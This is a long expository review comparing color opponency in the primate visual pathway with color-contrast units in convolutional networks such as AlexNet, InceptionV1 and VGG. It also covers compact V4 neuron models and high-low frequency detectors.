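AlexNet learned to classify photographs, and researchers then searched it for V4-like units. Another approach is to train a network on V4 recordings and compress it until people can understand how it works. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a model with 60 million parameters, alternating between recording and training so that each round of recordings improved it. They then compressed it into separate models of individual neurons, each with roughly 12,000 parameters and comparable accuracy.

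The compact models have similar filters in their early layers. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports that these include filters for edges, curves and color contrasts, and that each model has fewer than 200 filters in total. The models diverge between the third and fourth layers, where each combines the shared signals differently to detect dots, curves or textures.

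This is closer than the AlexNet experiment to testing whether the two systems build curvature in the same way. Edges, curves and color contrasts make up much of the early layers of InceptionV1, and they also appear here, in a network that learned from a macaque's neurons instead of labels. The evidence is still indirect because the models are convolutional networks, whose design favors small local filters whatever they learn from.

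Cowley and colleagues analyzed the model of one neuron that prefers small dots. According to ScienceBlog, its preference for dots of a certain size depends on six components, of which four detect corner-like curves at the edges of a dot and two are inhibitory. The model uses curvature to detect dots, much as later units in a network use curve detectors to detect circles. A physiologist who tested the real neuron only with arcs might record a preference for tight curves and miss its preference for dots.

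The researchers present the arrangement as a hypothesis about the cortex. A compact model gives one way to compute a neuron's responses, but a different circuit could produce the same ones. Confirming the hypothesis would require finding cells that respond to the corner-like curves and showing that they excite the dot-preferring neuron.

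## What is color opponency in primate vision?

InceptionV1's first layer contains many color-contrast detectors, units that one color excites and another suppresses. Physiologists use "opponent" more narrowly, for a neuron that one type of light receptor excites and another inhibits. Psychologists use the same word for pairs of colors that people never see mixed, such as red and green. Researchers long treated the physiological and psychological meanings as the same, and some now argue that this was a mistake.

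### Cone signals and their differences

Daylight vision begins with three types of cone cell in the retina. L cones respond best to long wavelengths (around 560 nanometers), M cones to medium ones (around 530) and S cones to short ones (around 420). Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, and the L and M bands overlap almost entirely.

A single cone cannot signal color, because its response depends on both the brightness and the wavelength of the light. A blue light of 467 nanometers and a yellow light of 582 nanometers can have the same effect on an M cone. The eye can tell such lights apart only by comparing the responses of different cone types.

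According to *Plasticity in perception*, these comparisons begin in the retina, and three pathways carry the resulting signals to different layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). The magnocellular pathway adds L and M signals, which gives a measure of brightness. The parvocellular pathway carries the difference between L and M, and the koniocellular pathway carries the difference between S and the other two.

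Vision adapts to the background, so researchers usually express a cone's response as a contrast, the proportional change from its response to the background:

L′ = (L − L₀) / L₀

M′ and S′ follow the same formula. The three signals are then, in a simple form,

luminance = L′ + M′

L−M = L′ − M′

S−(L+M) = S′ − (L′ + M′) / 2

Suppose a gray background gives each cone type a response of 100. A brighter gray that raises all three to 110 produces a luminance signal of 0.20 and no opponent signal, because the differences cancel. A reddish light with L at 107, M at 93 and S still at 100 produces only an L−M signal of 0.14. A lavender light that raises only S, to 170, produces an S−(L+M) signal of 0.70.

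These sizes are realistic. The display that Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used in *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* could raise the L-cone signal by 7 percent and the S-cone signal by 70 percent at equal brightness. The L range is small because light that excites L cones nearly always excites M cones too.

In 1966, Russell De Valois, Israel Abramov and Gerald Jacobs recorded the responses of macaque LGN cells to lights of many wavelengths and sorted the opponent cells into red-green and yellow-blue groups. A later statistical analysis of 147 cells from that study found that three basic patterns accounted for 93 percent of the variation in their responses.

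In 1984, Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie tested LGN cells with lights that varied around a neutral gray. Most of the color-sensitive cells responded best to changes along one of two directions, L−M or S alone. These "cardinal axes" define what is called DKL space, after the researchers' initials. At a fixed luminance, every hue in this space has an angle. An increase in L with a decrease in M is at 0° and looks reddish, and the opposite, at 180°, looks bluish-green. More S, at 90°, looks lavender, and less S, at 270°, looks lime.

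Two axes may not describe everything the retina sends to the brain. PsyPost's *Scientists identify mysterious retinal cells that could alter our understanding of color* describes ganglion cells whose responses fit neither axis. Sara Patterson, who led the study, cautioned that little is certain about them "other than that they exist".

### Single-opponent and double-opponent cells

A single-opponent cell compares cone types. A double-opponent cell also compares neighboring places. Imagine a receptive field with a left and a right half, and let *a* and *b* be the L−M signals from the two halves:

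single-opponent response = max(0, a + b)

double-opponent response = max(0, a − b)

If the reddish light from the earlier example fills the whole field, *a* and *b* are both 0.14, so the single-opponent cell gives 0.28 and the double-opponent cell gives 0. If the reddish light covers only the left side and an equally strong greenish light covers the right, *b* is −0.14, so the single-opponent cell gives 0 and the double-opponent cell gives 0.28. Swapping the two sides silences the double-opponent cell, just as reversing a light-dark edge silences a simple cell. *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception* (2018) describes single-opponent cells as responding to large areas of color and double-opponent cells as responding to color patterns.

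Double-opponent cells could also help an object keep its apparent color when the lighting changes. If redder light adds 0.05 to both halves, the response to the edge is still 0.28 because the change cancels.

Real single-opponent cells are more complicated, because the two cone types often feed different parts of the receptive field. For example, L cones may excite a cell through its center while M cones inhibit it through its surround. Uniform reddish light excites this cell, with a response of 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. A small spot of brighter gray that covers only the center also excites it, with a response of 0.10, because the surround contributes nothing, so the cell's response alone cannot distinguish a color from a small bright spot.

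*How We See Black and White* (2022) argues that midget ganglion cells, which compare L and M cones in the retina, are ideally suited to black-and-white vision and poorly suited to color. The argument is based partly on a computational model and is not settled, but it is a reason not to assume that every cone-opponent cell serves color vision.

### Color cells in V1

The first double-opponent cells in the primate visual system are in V1. Elizabeth Johnson, Michael Hawken and Robert Shapley looked for them using striped patterns that varied either only in color or only in luminance, matched for cone contrast. They classified each neuron by the ratio of its best responses to the two kinds of pattern. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* recounts that many neurons responded almost equally well to both, and that most of these were as selective for the orientation and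 width of colored stripes as for those of light and dark stripes. A minority responded mainly to color, had no preferred orientation and favored broad stripes, much as the single-opponent cell above would.

The group later renamed the neurons that responded to both patterns "double-opponent" and estimated that they make up about 30 percent of V1 neurons. The ratio alone could not justify that name, since it does not show which colors excite a neuron or where in its receptive field.

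In 2001, Bevil Conway flashed pairs of bars, each of which changed the response of a different cone type. Most of the color-sensitive V1 neurons responded best when two such bars appeared side by side. In 2006, Conway and Margaret Livingstone mapped receptive fields point by point with spots that affected one cone type at a time. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* describes the resulting double-opponent fields as approximately circular. *A Compound Computational Model for Filling-In Processes Triggered by Edges* notes that many other studies report double-opponent cells that prefer one orientation. The difference matters for comparisons with networks because a circular field suits a colored spot against a background of another color, while an oriented field suits color edges at a particular tilt.

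Mapping with one cone type at a time can miss interactions between cone types. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* (De, Horwitz and Pasternak, 2022) reported an experiment that varied all three cone types together. Two awake macaques looked at a fixed dot while a grid of 100 small squares changed color at random many times a second. The researchers averaged the patterns that appeared just before each of a neuron's spikes to find which colors, in which places, made it fire. If this average had two distinct regions, they merged the squares in each region into one large patch and continued the experiment with those two patches.

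Of the 98 neurons the researchers studied, 25 were double-opponent, 26 were simple cells that did not compare cone types, and 47 fitted neither group clearly. These proportions don't show how common double-opponent cells are in V1, because the researchers skipped neurons without two distinct regions. They also used strict criteria, and noted that other studies would probably have classified some of the 47 as double-opponent.

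The experiment mainly tested whether double-opponent cells subtract one region's signal from the other's, as in the formula above. Measuring firing rates alone would not answer this, because a neuron has a threshold and a maximum firing rate, which distort even a perfect subtraction. De and colleagues instead searched for different color edges that made a neuron fire at the same rate. If the cell subtracts, these edges satisfy *a* − *b* = constant and lie on a straight line when plotted. If it weights increases more heavily than decreases, for example, they lie on a curve, and the cell will respond to uniform surfaces as well as edges.

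A nonlinearity index compared how well a line and a curve predicted the results, with 0 meaning equally well and positive values favoring the curve. The medians were 0.10 for double-opponent cells, −0.01 for simple cells and 0.28 for the rest. The difference between double-opponent and simple cells was not statistically significant, but with about 25 cells in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Many double-opponent cells are thus roughly like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, except that they respond to cone differences instead of brightness. De and colleagues suspect that double-opponent cells and at least some of the unclassified cells lie on a continuum, and that some complex cells get their sensitivity to color from double-opponent input.

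### From two axes to many hues

In the cortex, preferred hues spread out beyond the two cardinal axes. Simple addition is enough to produce this. For equally strong stimuli around gray, the L−M signal is proportional to cos θ and the S signal to sin θ, where θ is the hue angle. A neuron that adds them with weights *p* and *q* has a response of

p cos θ + q sin θ = r cos(θ − φ)

This is the same cosine curve with its peak moved to φ, which can be any hue. Whatever the weights, the curve falls to half its height 60° from the peak, so a neuron with narrower tuning must do something other than add the two signals. Multiplying them, after setting negative values to zero, gives cos θ · sin θ = ½ sin 2θ, which peaks at 45°, between the axes, and falls to half its height 30° from the peak.

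*Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* (Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos, 2020) used this kind of multiplication in a model of the route from the LGN to V4. The researchers set the model's weights from known physiology instead of training it. Responses fell to half their peak at an average of 53° from the preferred hue in the model's single-opponent V2 cells, and 30° in its multiplying cells. Daniel Kiper and colleagues also found broadly and narrowly tuned groups in recordings from real V2 neurons. The model shows that multiplication could produce the narrow group, but it does not show that V2 neurons actually multiply.

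Researchers disagree about how early the change begins. Mehrani and colleagues cite studies that found LGN-like preferences in V1, but also one by Thomas Wachtler and colleagues in which most V1 neurons preferred hues away from the axes. In V2, Kiper's group found no favored direction.

Du and colleagues compared V1, V2 and V4 directly by imaging all three areas in three anesthetized macaques, using the camera method that Tang and colleagues used for curvature. The stimuli were striped patterns in eight hues, spaced 45° apart in DKL space. In V1, the patches that preferred the S-cone hue were significantly smaller than those for other hues. The difference was smaller in V2 and almost absent in V4. A classifier that guessed the hue from the activity pattern was more accurate for V2 than for V1, and most accurate for V4. With this method, small S-cone patches in V1 could mean that these neurons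 are scattered rather than rare.

Recordings from single neurons support the result for areas beyond V2. In *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) analyzed 300 neurons from "globs", millimeter-sized patches around V4 and the back of IT that respond strongly to color, and 181 from the areas between them. Each neuron had been tested with its preferred bar in 135 colors, at three levels of luminance. The researchers compared the recordings with simulated populations of neurons that had different tuning widths and different mixes of preferred hues. The simulation that best matched the globs had narrower tuning than a cosine and covered the hues almost evenly, with some bias toward reds and yellows.

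The colors in that experiment were as saturated as the monitor allowed, so some hues were more vivid than others and may have caused stronger responses. Bohon and colleagues corrected for this in the simulations by assuming that responses grow in proportion to saturation, which nobody had tested. Their finding that the globs do not simply repeat the LGN's two axes is better supported than the exact distribution of hues.

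### Are the cardinal axes red-green and blue-yellow?

The German physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that all hues are combinations of red, green, yellow and blue. He treated red and green as one opposed pair and yellow and blue as another, because nobody sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision* (Hurvich and Jameson, 1957) revived this idea and supported it with measurements. For example, an observer looked at an orange light and added green light until no red remained and the light looked pure yellow. The amount of green light added served as a measure of the orange light's redness.

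Observers agreed closely about where this yellow lies. After physiologists found opponent cells in the LGN, researchers naturally identified Hering's pairs with the two types of cell, and the names "red-green" and "blue-yellow" stuck.

The cardinal directions do not match pure red, yellow, green and blue, however. Bohon and colleagues list the angles of both in a color space designed so that colors the same distance apart look equally different. Each pure hue is between 21° and 42° from the nearest cardinal direction. The S-cone axis, for instance, runs from lavender to lime instead of from blue to yellow.

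This mismatch disproves only the simplest version of Hering's physiology. Russell and Karen De Valois suggested in 1993 that later cells could rotate the axes toward red-green and blue-yellow by adding S signals to L−M signals or subtracting them, as the cosine formula above allows. It is still unknown whether any later area singles out those four hues. A preliminary analysis suggested that the glob neurons might, but critics attributed the result to uneven saturation, and the simulations by Bohon and colleagues favored nearly even coverage of hues.

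Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, questioned the perceptual half of the theory too. People in industrialized countries may agree about pure yellow because they learn as children that red, yellow, green and blue are basic colors. To test this, the researchers asked 58 Tsimane' people from the Bolivian Amazon, whose language has no consistent word for yellow, and 21 English speakers to choose the color chip that was least red and least green. English speakers consistently chose yellows, but the Tsimane' chose chips from a much wider range. The 31 Tsimane' participants who also spoke Spanish, which has a word for yellow, made similar choices to those who did not, so having the word is not enough to produce agreement.

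In 2023, the same researchers concluded that both parts of the theory are wrong. They proposed that the retina's cone differences efficiently encode wavelength while preserving fine spatial detail, and that color categories reflect what people use colors for.

The Tsimane' result may have a different explanation. For many Tsimane' speakers, the word for green also covers blue. Only 42 percent of Tsimane' speakers chose the most popular chip as the best green, compared with 90 percent of English speakers. People with a broader idea of green might disagree more about what counts as not green. The researchers checked that both groups understood the words, and both groups most often chose the same chip as the best green. This makes a gross misunderstanding unlikely, but the difference in consistency remains.

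Supporters of the theory can also cite a brain signal that peaks slightly earlier for the four pure hues than for others, although color-naming habits might explain the difference too.

Two papers offer evidence against the theory that does not depend on the Tsimane'. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023) disputes that the 1957 method reveals how the brain recombines cone signals. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) challenges another familiar argument for Hering's pairs, which is based on the colors people see after staring at a strong hue. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues still described the theory as influential in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, presented at a conference in May 2026.

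This dispute does not affect the evidence for cone opponency, which physiologists define by cone signals, not color names. A network trained on photographs receives the red, green and blue values of pixels instead of cone signals, so a unit that prefers red to green is not automatically opponent in the physiological sense.

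## Are color units in networks opponent in the same sense?

Researchers who study InceptionV1 call a unit a "color-contrast detector" if it responds where one color meets a roughly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that such units and Gabor filters make up most of the first layer in every vision model they have examined. In the fourth layer, many color units instead compare a color with the absence of color. That layer also contains black-and-white detectors, whose large weights are almost all negative, so they fire roughly when no color unit in the layer below does.

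Colors inhibit a black-and-white detector, but no color excites it, so a physiologist would not call it color-opponent. To decide whether the color-contrast detectors are opponent, a physiologist would need to know which signals they compare and whether the second color pushes the response below its resting level.

### Color and black-and-white branches

AlexNet's designers trained it on two graphics processors, so they split its first two layers into two separate branches. During training, one branch developed black-and-white Gabor filters and the other developed coarse color detectors, a specialization the designers had not planned.

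Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that the same split returns when AlexNet is retrained, when the early layers of other networks are divided in two, and when the training photographs come from Places instead of ImageNet. Flachot's doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), compared 34 new copies of AlexNet and an existing one. The separation exceeded chance in 32 of the 35 and was nearly complete in many. Copies with a cleaner split tended to be slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than half a percent across all the copies.

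The branches seem to reveal a grouping of units that exists even without them. InceptionV1's first two layers have no branches, so Voss and colleagues looked at which units in the first connect strongly to which units in the second. They ignored the sign of the weights and used singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated color units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. When they then trained a small network with four branches, it developed a fine black-and-white branch, a medium branch that was mostly black-and-white, a medium color branch and a coarse color branch.

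They attribute this to a feedback loop during training, in which the first half of a branch forms features that the second half can use, and the second half comes to depend on them. The same process may operate deeper in the network. In InceptionV1's fourth layer, all nine black-and-white detectors are in a branch with five-by-five filters, which contains 32 of the layer's 256 units. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 100 million, although the branch's larger filters may also have contributed.

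The primate visual system has similar divisions. The lateral geniculate nucleus sends brightness and cone-difference signals through partly separate layers. Area V2 has two types of stripe, one sensitive to orientation or luminance and the other containing color-selective neurons. Voss and colleagues, who lack expertise in neuroscience, mention the stripes as an analogy but are unsure how useful it is.

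The analogy is weaker in V1, where many neurons respond about equally well to colored and to light-dark stripes, and most of these prefer a particular orientation, whereas AlexNet's oriented filters are mostly in the black-and-white branch. The match in spatial scale is better. In *Exploring Neural Representations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Through Data-Driven Models*, Bartsch found that color signals at the center of gaze in V1 are coarser than luminance signals, much as AlexNet's color detectors are coarser than its Gabor filters.

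In a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes pointed out that many of their colleagues would expect each cortical area to need its own developmental instructions. The networks specialize without such instructions, but this doesn't show that the cortex does too.

### Why a red-minus-green filter is not an L−M cell

Consider a filter that covers a single pixel and has a weight of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. It looks like an L−M cell, which L cones excite and M cones inhibit. But the red value of a pixel is the strength of a display's red light, not the response of an L cone. On a display that follows the common sRGB standard, the cones respond approximately as follows:

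L = 0.314R + 0.640G + 0.046B

M = 0.155R + 0.758G + 0.087B

S = 0.018R + 0.109G + 0.873B

Here *R*, *G* and *B* are the intensities of the three lights, from 0 to 1, and white light gives a response of 1 in every cone type. The green light excites L cones about twice as strongly as the red light does. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

L − M = 0.159R − 0.118G − 0.041B

So an L−M cell compares red with a mixture of green and blue, while the filter ignores blue altogether.

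An example of the effect uses a gray background with all three intensities at 0.4 and two lights from the earlier discussion of cone signals. The reddish light raises the L-cone response by 7 percent and lowers the M-cone response by 7 percent. The lavender light raises only the S-cone response, by 70 percent.

| Light | R, G, B intensities | L−M signal | Red-minus-green filter | Filter on gamma-encoded values |
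|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray background | 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reddish | 0.683, 0.304, 0.406 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lavender | 0.447, 0.353, 0.726 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The filter responds to the lavender light about a quarter as strongly as to the reddish one, even though neither L nor M cones can detect the change to lavender. An experimenter who tested the filter with these two lights would conclude that it combines all three cone types.

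The last column reflects a second difference. Image files do not store intensities directly. They store gamma-encoded values, which use more of the available range for dark shades. For all but the darkest shades, the sRGB formula turns an intensity *x* into

v = 1.055 · x^(1/2.4) − 0.055

The encoding changes how the filter responds to the same surface in different light. Suppose a surface reflects twice as much red as green. In bright light the red and green intensities are 0.8 and 0.4, and the filter gives 0.24 on the encoded values. In a quarter of the light the intensities are 0.2 and 0.1, and the filter gives 0.14. An L−M cell adapted to the background in each case would respond equally to both.

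Programs also usually normalize images before training. A common recipe for ImageNet subtracts each channel's average encoded value (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divides the result by the channel's standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Zero then stands for the average color of ImageNet, a slightly warm gray, in every picture, whereas cones adapt to the background in front of them. Because each channel has its own average and divisor, the filter's response to the gray background in the table is now −0.15 instead of 0.

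A network could undo part of this, since a filter with weights of 0.159, −0.118 and −0.041 would compute L−M exactly from unencoded intensities. But training does not specifically reward that combination. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) expected units to line up with the extremes of red, green and blue, the input channels a network has to compare. On this view, "opponent" in a network means that channels oppose one another, and the correspondence with cones is an analogy between two kinds of input.

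### When does a color unit count as opponent?

Even in that looser sense, preferring two colors is not enough to make a unit opponent. In 2018, Rafegas and Vanrell measured color selectivity in VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the image patches that excited it most and calculated an index that was high when the patches had similar colors. According to Flachot, about 32 percent of the network's units were color-selective. In early layers, units that preferred two colors usually preferred roughly opposite ones, such as red and cyan or blue and yellow, while later units mostly preferred one hue.

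The 32 percent figure depends heavily on the method. Earlier measurements on AlexNet and VGG-19 put the proportion below 15 percent in every layer. Flachot suspects this was partly because the test photographs showed things like planes and sheep, whose color does little to identify them.

Harris and colleagues' more basic objection was that the patches that excite a unit do not reveal what inhibits it. For example, if *a* is the difference between a red and a cyan signal, a unit with the response |a| would have both red and cyan among the patches that excite it most, but neither color would inhibit it, and its response would not distinguish them. The same caution applies to recent work on other kinds of network. Colors dominate the early features of the three transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), and the compact models of V4 neurons that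 Cowley and colleagues published in 2026 contain color-contrast filters. These results show that color features recur widely, but not that the features are opponent.

In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) borrowed a test from physiology. They used each unit's response to a black image as its baseline, then showed the network uniform fields of different hues. They classified a unit as color-opponent if some hues raised its response above the baseline and others lowered it below. To find spatially opponent units, they repeated the procedure with gray stripes of different widths, orientations and positions. They classified units that passed both tests as double-opponent.

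This definition differs from the usual physiological one. An ideal double-opponent cell responds the same way to every uniform color, so it would fail the color test. A single-opponent cell with L cones in its center and M cones in its surround could pass both tests. Uniform red excites it, uniform green inhibits it, and gray stripes excite or inhibit it depending on whether a light or a dark stripe covers the center.

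The test allows no margin around the baseline, so a double-opponent unit whose two sides do not cancel exactly would also pass. The count of "double-opponent" units therefore includes units that a physiologist would classify differently. Flachot makes the related criticism that the striped patterns were gray, so they could not show how a unit responds to an edge between two colors.

### How a bottleneck changes the count

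Harris and colleagues applied the test to networks with a narrow layer, which they called a retinal bottleneck. The design came from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who had found that such a layer makes a network trained on gray images develop round, center-surround receptive fields like those in the retina. The first two convolutional layers represent the retina, and the second of these, the bottleneck, has 1 to 32 units. Zero to four more convolutional layers represent the ventral stream.

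The researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They trained ten networks for each combination of six bottleneck widths and five depths, which made 300 networks. Eight more sets, trained under other conditions, brought the total to 2,490.

As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of color-opponent units rose in the second layer, approaching 100 percent when that layer had a single unit, and fell in the next layer. Most of the color-opponent units in the second layer were also spatially opponent. In networks with wider bottlenecks, up to half the units were non-opponent, and the layers did not differ in this orderly way.

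A likely reason is that a layer with one or two units has to pass on as much useful information as possible. The three color channels of a photograph rise and fall together, so a unit that signals a difference between them adds more information than another unit that signals brightness. Harris and colleagues suggest that the layer after a narrow bottleneck preserves this code and builds units tuned to narrower ranges of hue.

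The bottleneck layer resembles the retina, but the first layer after a narrow bottleneck is mostly non-opponent, unlike V1, where many neurons are opponent, as retinal ganglion cells often are. Harris and colleagues acknowledged this inconsistency and noted that their model of the cortex is highly simplified. The position of opponent units also depended on the distance from the network's output. When the researchers added a layer at the end, the pattern moved one layer later. The retina's place in the visual pathway is fixed, which is another reason not to treat the second layer as a model retina.

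The most common opposition in the 2020 study was between green and magenta, which the 2019 study had described as red-green. The distinction matters because a green-magenta unit sets green against red and blue together, while an L−M cell sets red against green and blue.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time to find out what opponency depends on:

| Condition | Effect on color units |
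|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | No color-opponent units |
| Color channels shuffled at random | Most color opponency disappears, while spatial opponency remains |
| All hues rotated by 90° | Most preferred hues move to the nearest extreme of red, green and blue |
| Images converted to CIELAB, a space built on opposed color pairs | Nearly the same counts, with preferences mainly for green and blue |
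| Photographs of house numbers | Little color opponency |
| ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels | More opponent units only with very narrow bottlenecks |

The most informative condition kept the pixel values but shuffled the color channels, so a banana could be yellow in one picture and purple in another. Without a reliable link between color and category, the networks formed few color-opponent units. The house-number results support the same interpretation, because color helps little in telling a 3 from an 8.

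The ImageNet result limits how far we can generalize the bottleneck effect. These networks classified only 5 to 20 percent of the photographs correctly, so they had not learned the task well. On scene photographs at the same resolution, where the largest networks reached 80 percent accuracy, opponent units were much more common. However, the orderly difference between layers appeared only with a bottleneck of one unit.

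### Preferred hues from layer to layer

In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner asked whether AlexNet's color units favor particular axes, as cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus do. They applied principal component analysis to the colors in the training photographs, rotating the red, green and blue axes until the signals along the new axes were uncorrelated. They then expressed each first-layer filter's preference as two angles, one for its hue and one for how much it favors brightness over color.

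In each of the 35 copies, about half of the 96 filters were mostly sensitive to color and the rest mostly to brightness. The color filters were linear and broadly tuned, and their preferred hues tended to lie along the two uncorrelated color axes. Flachot and Gegenfurtner compared these axes with the L−M and S−(L+M) axes, which also remove much of the correlation between cone signals.

Both the brain and the networks seem to recode their inputs to reduce redundancy, but the brain starts with cone signals and the networks with pixel values, so their color axes need not match. The tendency in AlexNet was also loose, since the two axes emerged only when the researchers pooled the filters from all 35 copies of the network.

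To test deeper layers, the researchers showed the network colored disks on a gray background. Later layers responded less overall, which Flachot attributes to the disks being simple, since later units prefer complicated shapes. But the last convolutional layer responded strongly to colored disks relative to gray ones. Flachot compares this with the high color sensitivity of V4 and a neighboring area in humans.

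Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, replaced the disks with a separate stimulus for each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They searched the 1.2 million training photographs for the patch that most excited the unit and divided that patch into segments by color. Then they changed the hue of one segment at a time while keeping the pattern of light and dark, which preserved the shape that the unit responds to most strongly.

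Double-opponent units were common in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of the VGG networks. Flachot attributes the difference to receptive field size. Units with receptive fields smaller than about ten pixels across usually preferred one hue throughout, while units with larger ones could compare hues between places. The VGG networks use three-by-three filters, so their receptive fields take several layers to reach that size. Whether a layer contains double-opponent units therefore depends partly on the network's architecture, which is chosen before training.

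Recoloring also tested for inhibition. The unit usually responded less when a segment had the wrong hue than when it was gray. A linear opponent unit would behave this way, since any hue more than 90° from its preferred one lowers its response below that to gray. Comparing with gray is closer to physiologists' procedure than comparing with black, because they usually measure color responses around a gray background.

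Less expectedly, the networks were least accurate when the researchers rotated the hues by about 90°, and they then did worse than on grayscale versions of the same photographs. Some units preferred two hues in the same segment, usually opposite ones, which may be why a 180° rotation did less harm. Humans also take longer to recognize a scene in the wrong colors than in gray.

The networks differ most clearly from the brain in how hue preferences change from early to later stages. In the macaque, most color cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus prefer one of two color axes, and preferences become more varied in the cortex. In the three networks, preferred hues were widely spread in early layers and narrowed with depth to a single axis from blue to orange. Flachot describes the two progressions as almost opposite. The experiments used different stimuli and color spaces, but these differences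 are unlikely to reverse a trend.

The colors of objects may explain the narrowing. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, reports that objects in several image collections overwhelmingly have orangish colors. It also estimates that several networks, like people, are more sensitive to changes in hue than to changes in chroma, or vividness. When people looked at rendered objects, they showed this advantage for hue with orangish colors but not purplish ones. Devoting later layers to the hues that objects have could help a network classify them. But primates have to recognize objects too, so this doesn't explain why their preferences spread out instead.

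### Color and brightness edges

In *Color and luminance processing in V1 complex cells and artificial neural networks*, Bun and Horwitz (2023) looked for counterparts of V1's complex cells in the second convolutional layer of networks trained to recognize objects. They selected units whose responses stayed the same when a striped pattern slid sideways, then tested how each unit combined color and luminance.

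Some of the units responded to a nonlinear combination of luminance and color, others to luminance alone, and very few to color alone. Bun and Horwitz reviewed published recordings and concluded that V1 complex cells have a similar distribution.

They suggest that combining color and luminance helps find object boundaries, where both often change at once. Lighting can reverse which side of a boundary is brighter, and a unit that accepts either direction is less affected. Few units accept either direction for color alone, and they suggest this is because such units would duplicate information available elsewhere.

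The match covers both preference and invariance, which is a stricter standard than a shared preferred color. But the recordings came from experiments with various stimuli, and the researchers did not show the units and neurons the same images. The match also fits poorly with a simple reading of AlexNet's branches. Color and brightness can stay separate in the first layer of one network while units in the second layer of another combine them.

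### Color categories

People divide the continuous range of hues into categories such as red and green. De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, tested whether a network trained on ImageNet does something similar. They replaced the last layer of the network, a ResNet-18, and trained only the new layer to classify images of colored words by hue. The training words came in a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested the network on words of every hue to see where it switched from one answer to the next.

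The borders mostly stayed in place when the training bands moved. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, they would have moved with the bands. Combining runs with four to nine bands gave about seven borders. The results overlapped 74 percent with a simulated network that had fixed categories and 48 percent with one whose borders moved freely.

Ten people then did a similar task, matching a colored spot to one of seven colored disks. Their categories resembled the network's, with narrow ones between red and yellow and a wide one for green. A separate search for the borders that made colors easiest for the network to learn found similar borders, except between green and turquoise, where people also disagree most.

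The hues followed the edge of the display's range of colors, so the network and the people may have agreed partly because of how that circle spaces its hues. A control suggests this is not the whole explanation. When De Vries and colleagues trained the same design on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes, the resulting color borders were much less like those of humans. But that task has two categories instead of a thousand, so the network may have needed color less. The researchers also found that the distribution of colors in ImageNet could explain part of the result.

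These categories are not evidence that the network contains opponent units. Their borders show what the whole layer distinguishes, and many kinds of color tuning could produce them. The categories don't support Hering's theory either, since seven regions of hue do not imply two opposed pairs.

### Training, design and image statistics

Opponency comes from training on images with consistent colors, since random networks lacked it and shuffling the color channels mostly removed it. Network design affects how many opponent units form and in which layer, and the pixel format largely determines which colors oppose each other. In the hue-rotation experiment, one group of units preferred orange-red in normal photographs and green in the altered ones, a shift of exactly 90°, so their preference followed the photographs rather than the color channels. Those units are better candidates for a match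 with neurons in the brain that depends on the colors of the world.

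## What are high-low frequency detectors?

High-low frequency detectors are units in InceptionV1 that fire where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, much as color-contrast detectors fire where one color meets another. In a photograph of a bird against an out-of-focus garden, the feathers are full of fine detail (high spatial frequencies), while the garden has only gradual changes (low spatial frequencies). A high-low frequency detector responds along the border between them if the fine pattern is on the side the unit prefers.

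*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen such units among the 256 in mixed3a, the network's fourth layer. The OpenAI group had not expected to find them, so the worry that researchers see what they have learned to expect applies less here than to curve detectors.

### What makes the units fire

The images the group computed to excite these units all have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For unit 136, it also computed a batch of images that had to differ from one another, and all of them had the same contrast.

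The photographs that most excited unit 136 often showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as a microphone's metal lattice or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others had no blurred background, such as one of a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen and one of a watermark's lettering. The units therefore respond to a change in the fineness of detail even where no object ends, unlike detectors of object boundaries.

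In a controlled test, the group drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated them and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. Covering every orientation takes a full turn because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides.

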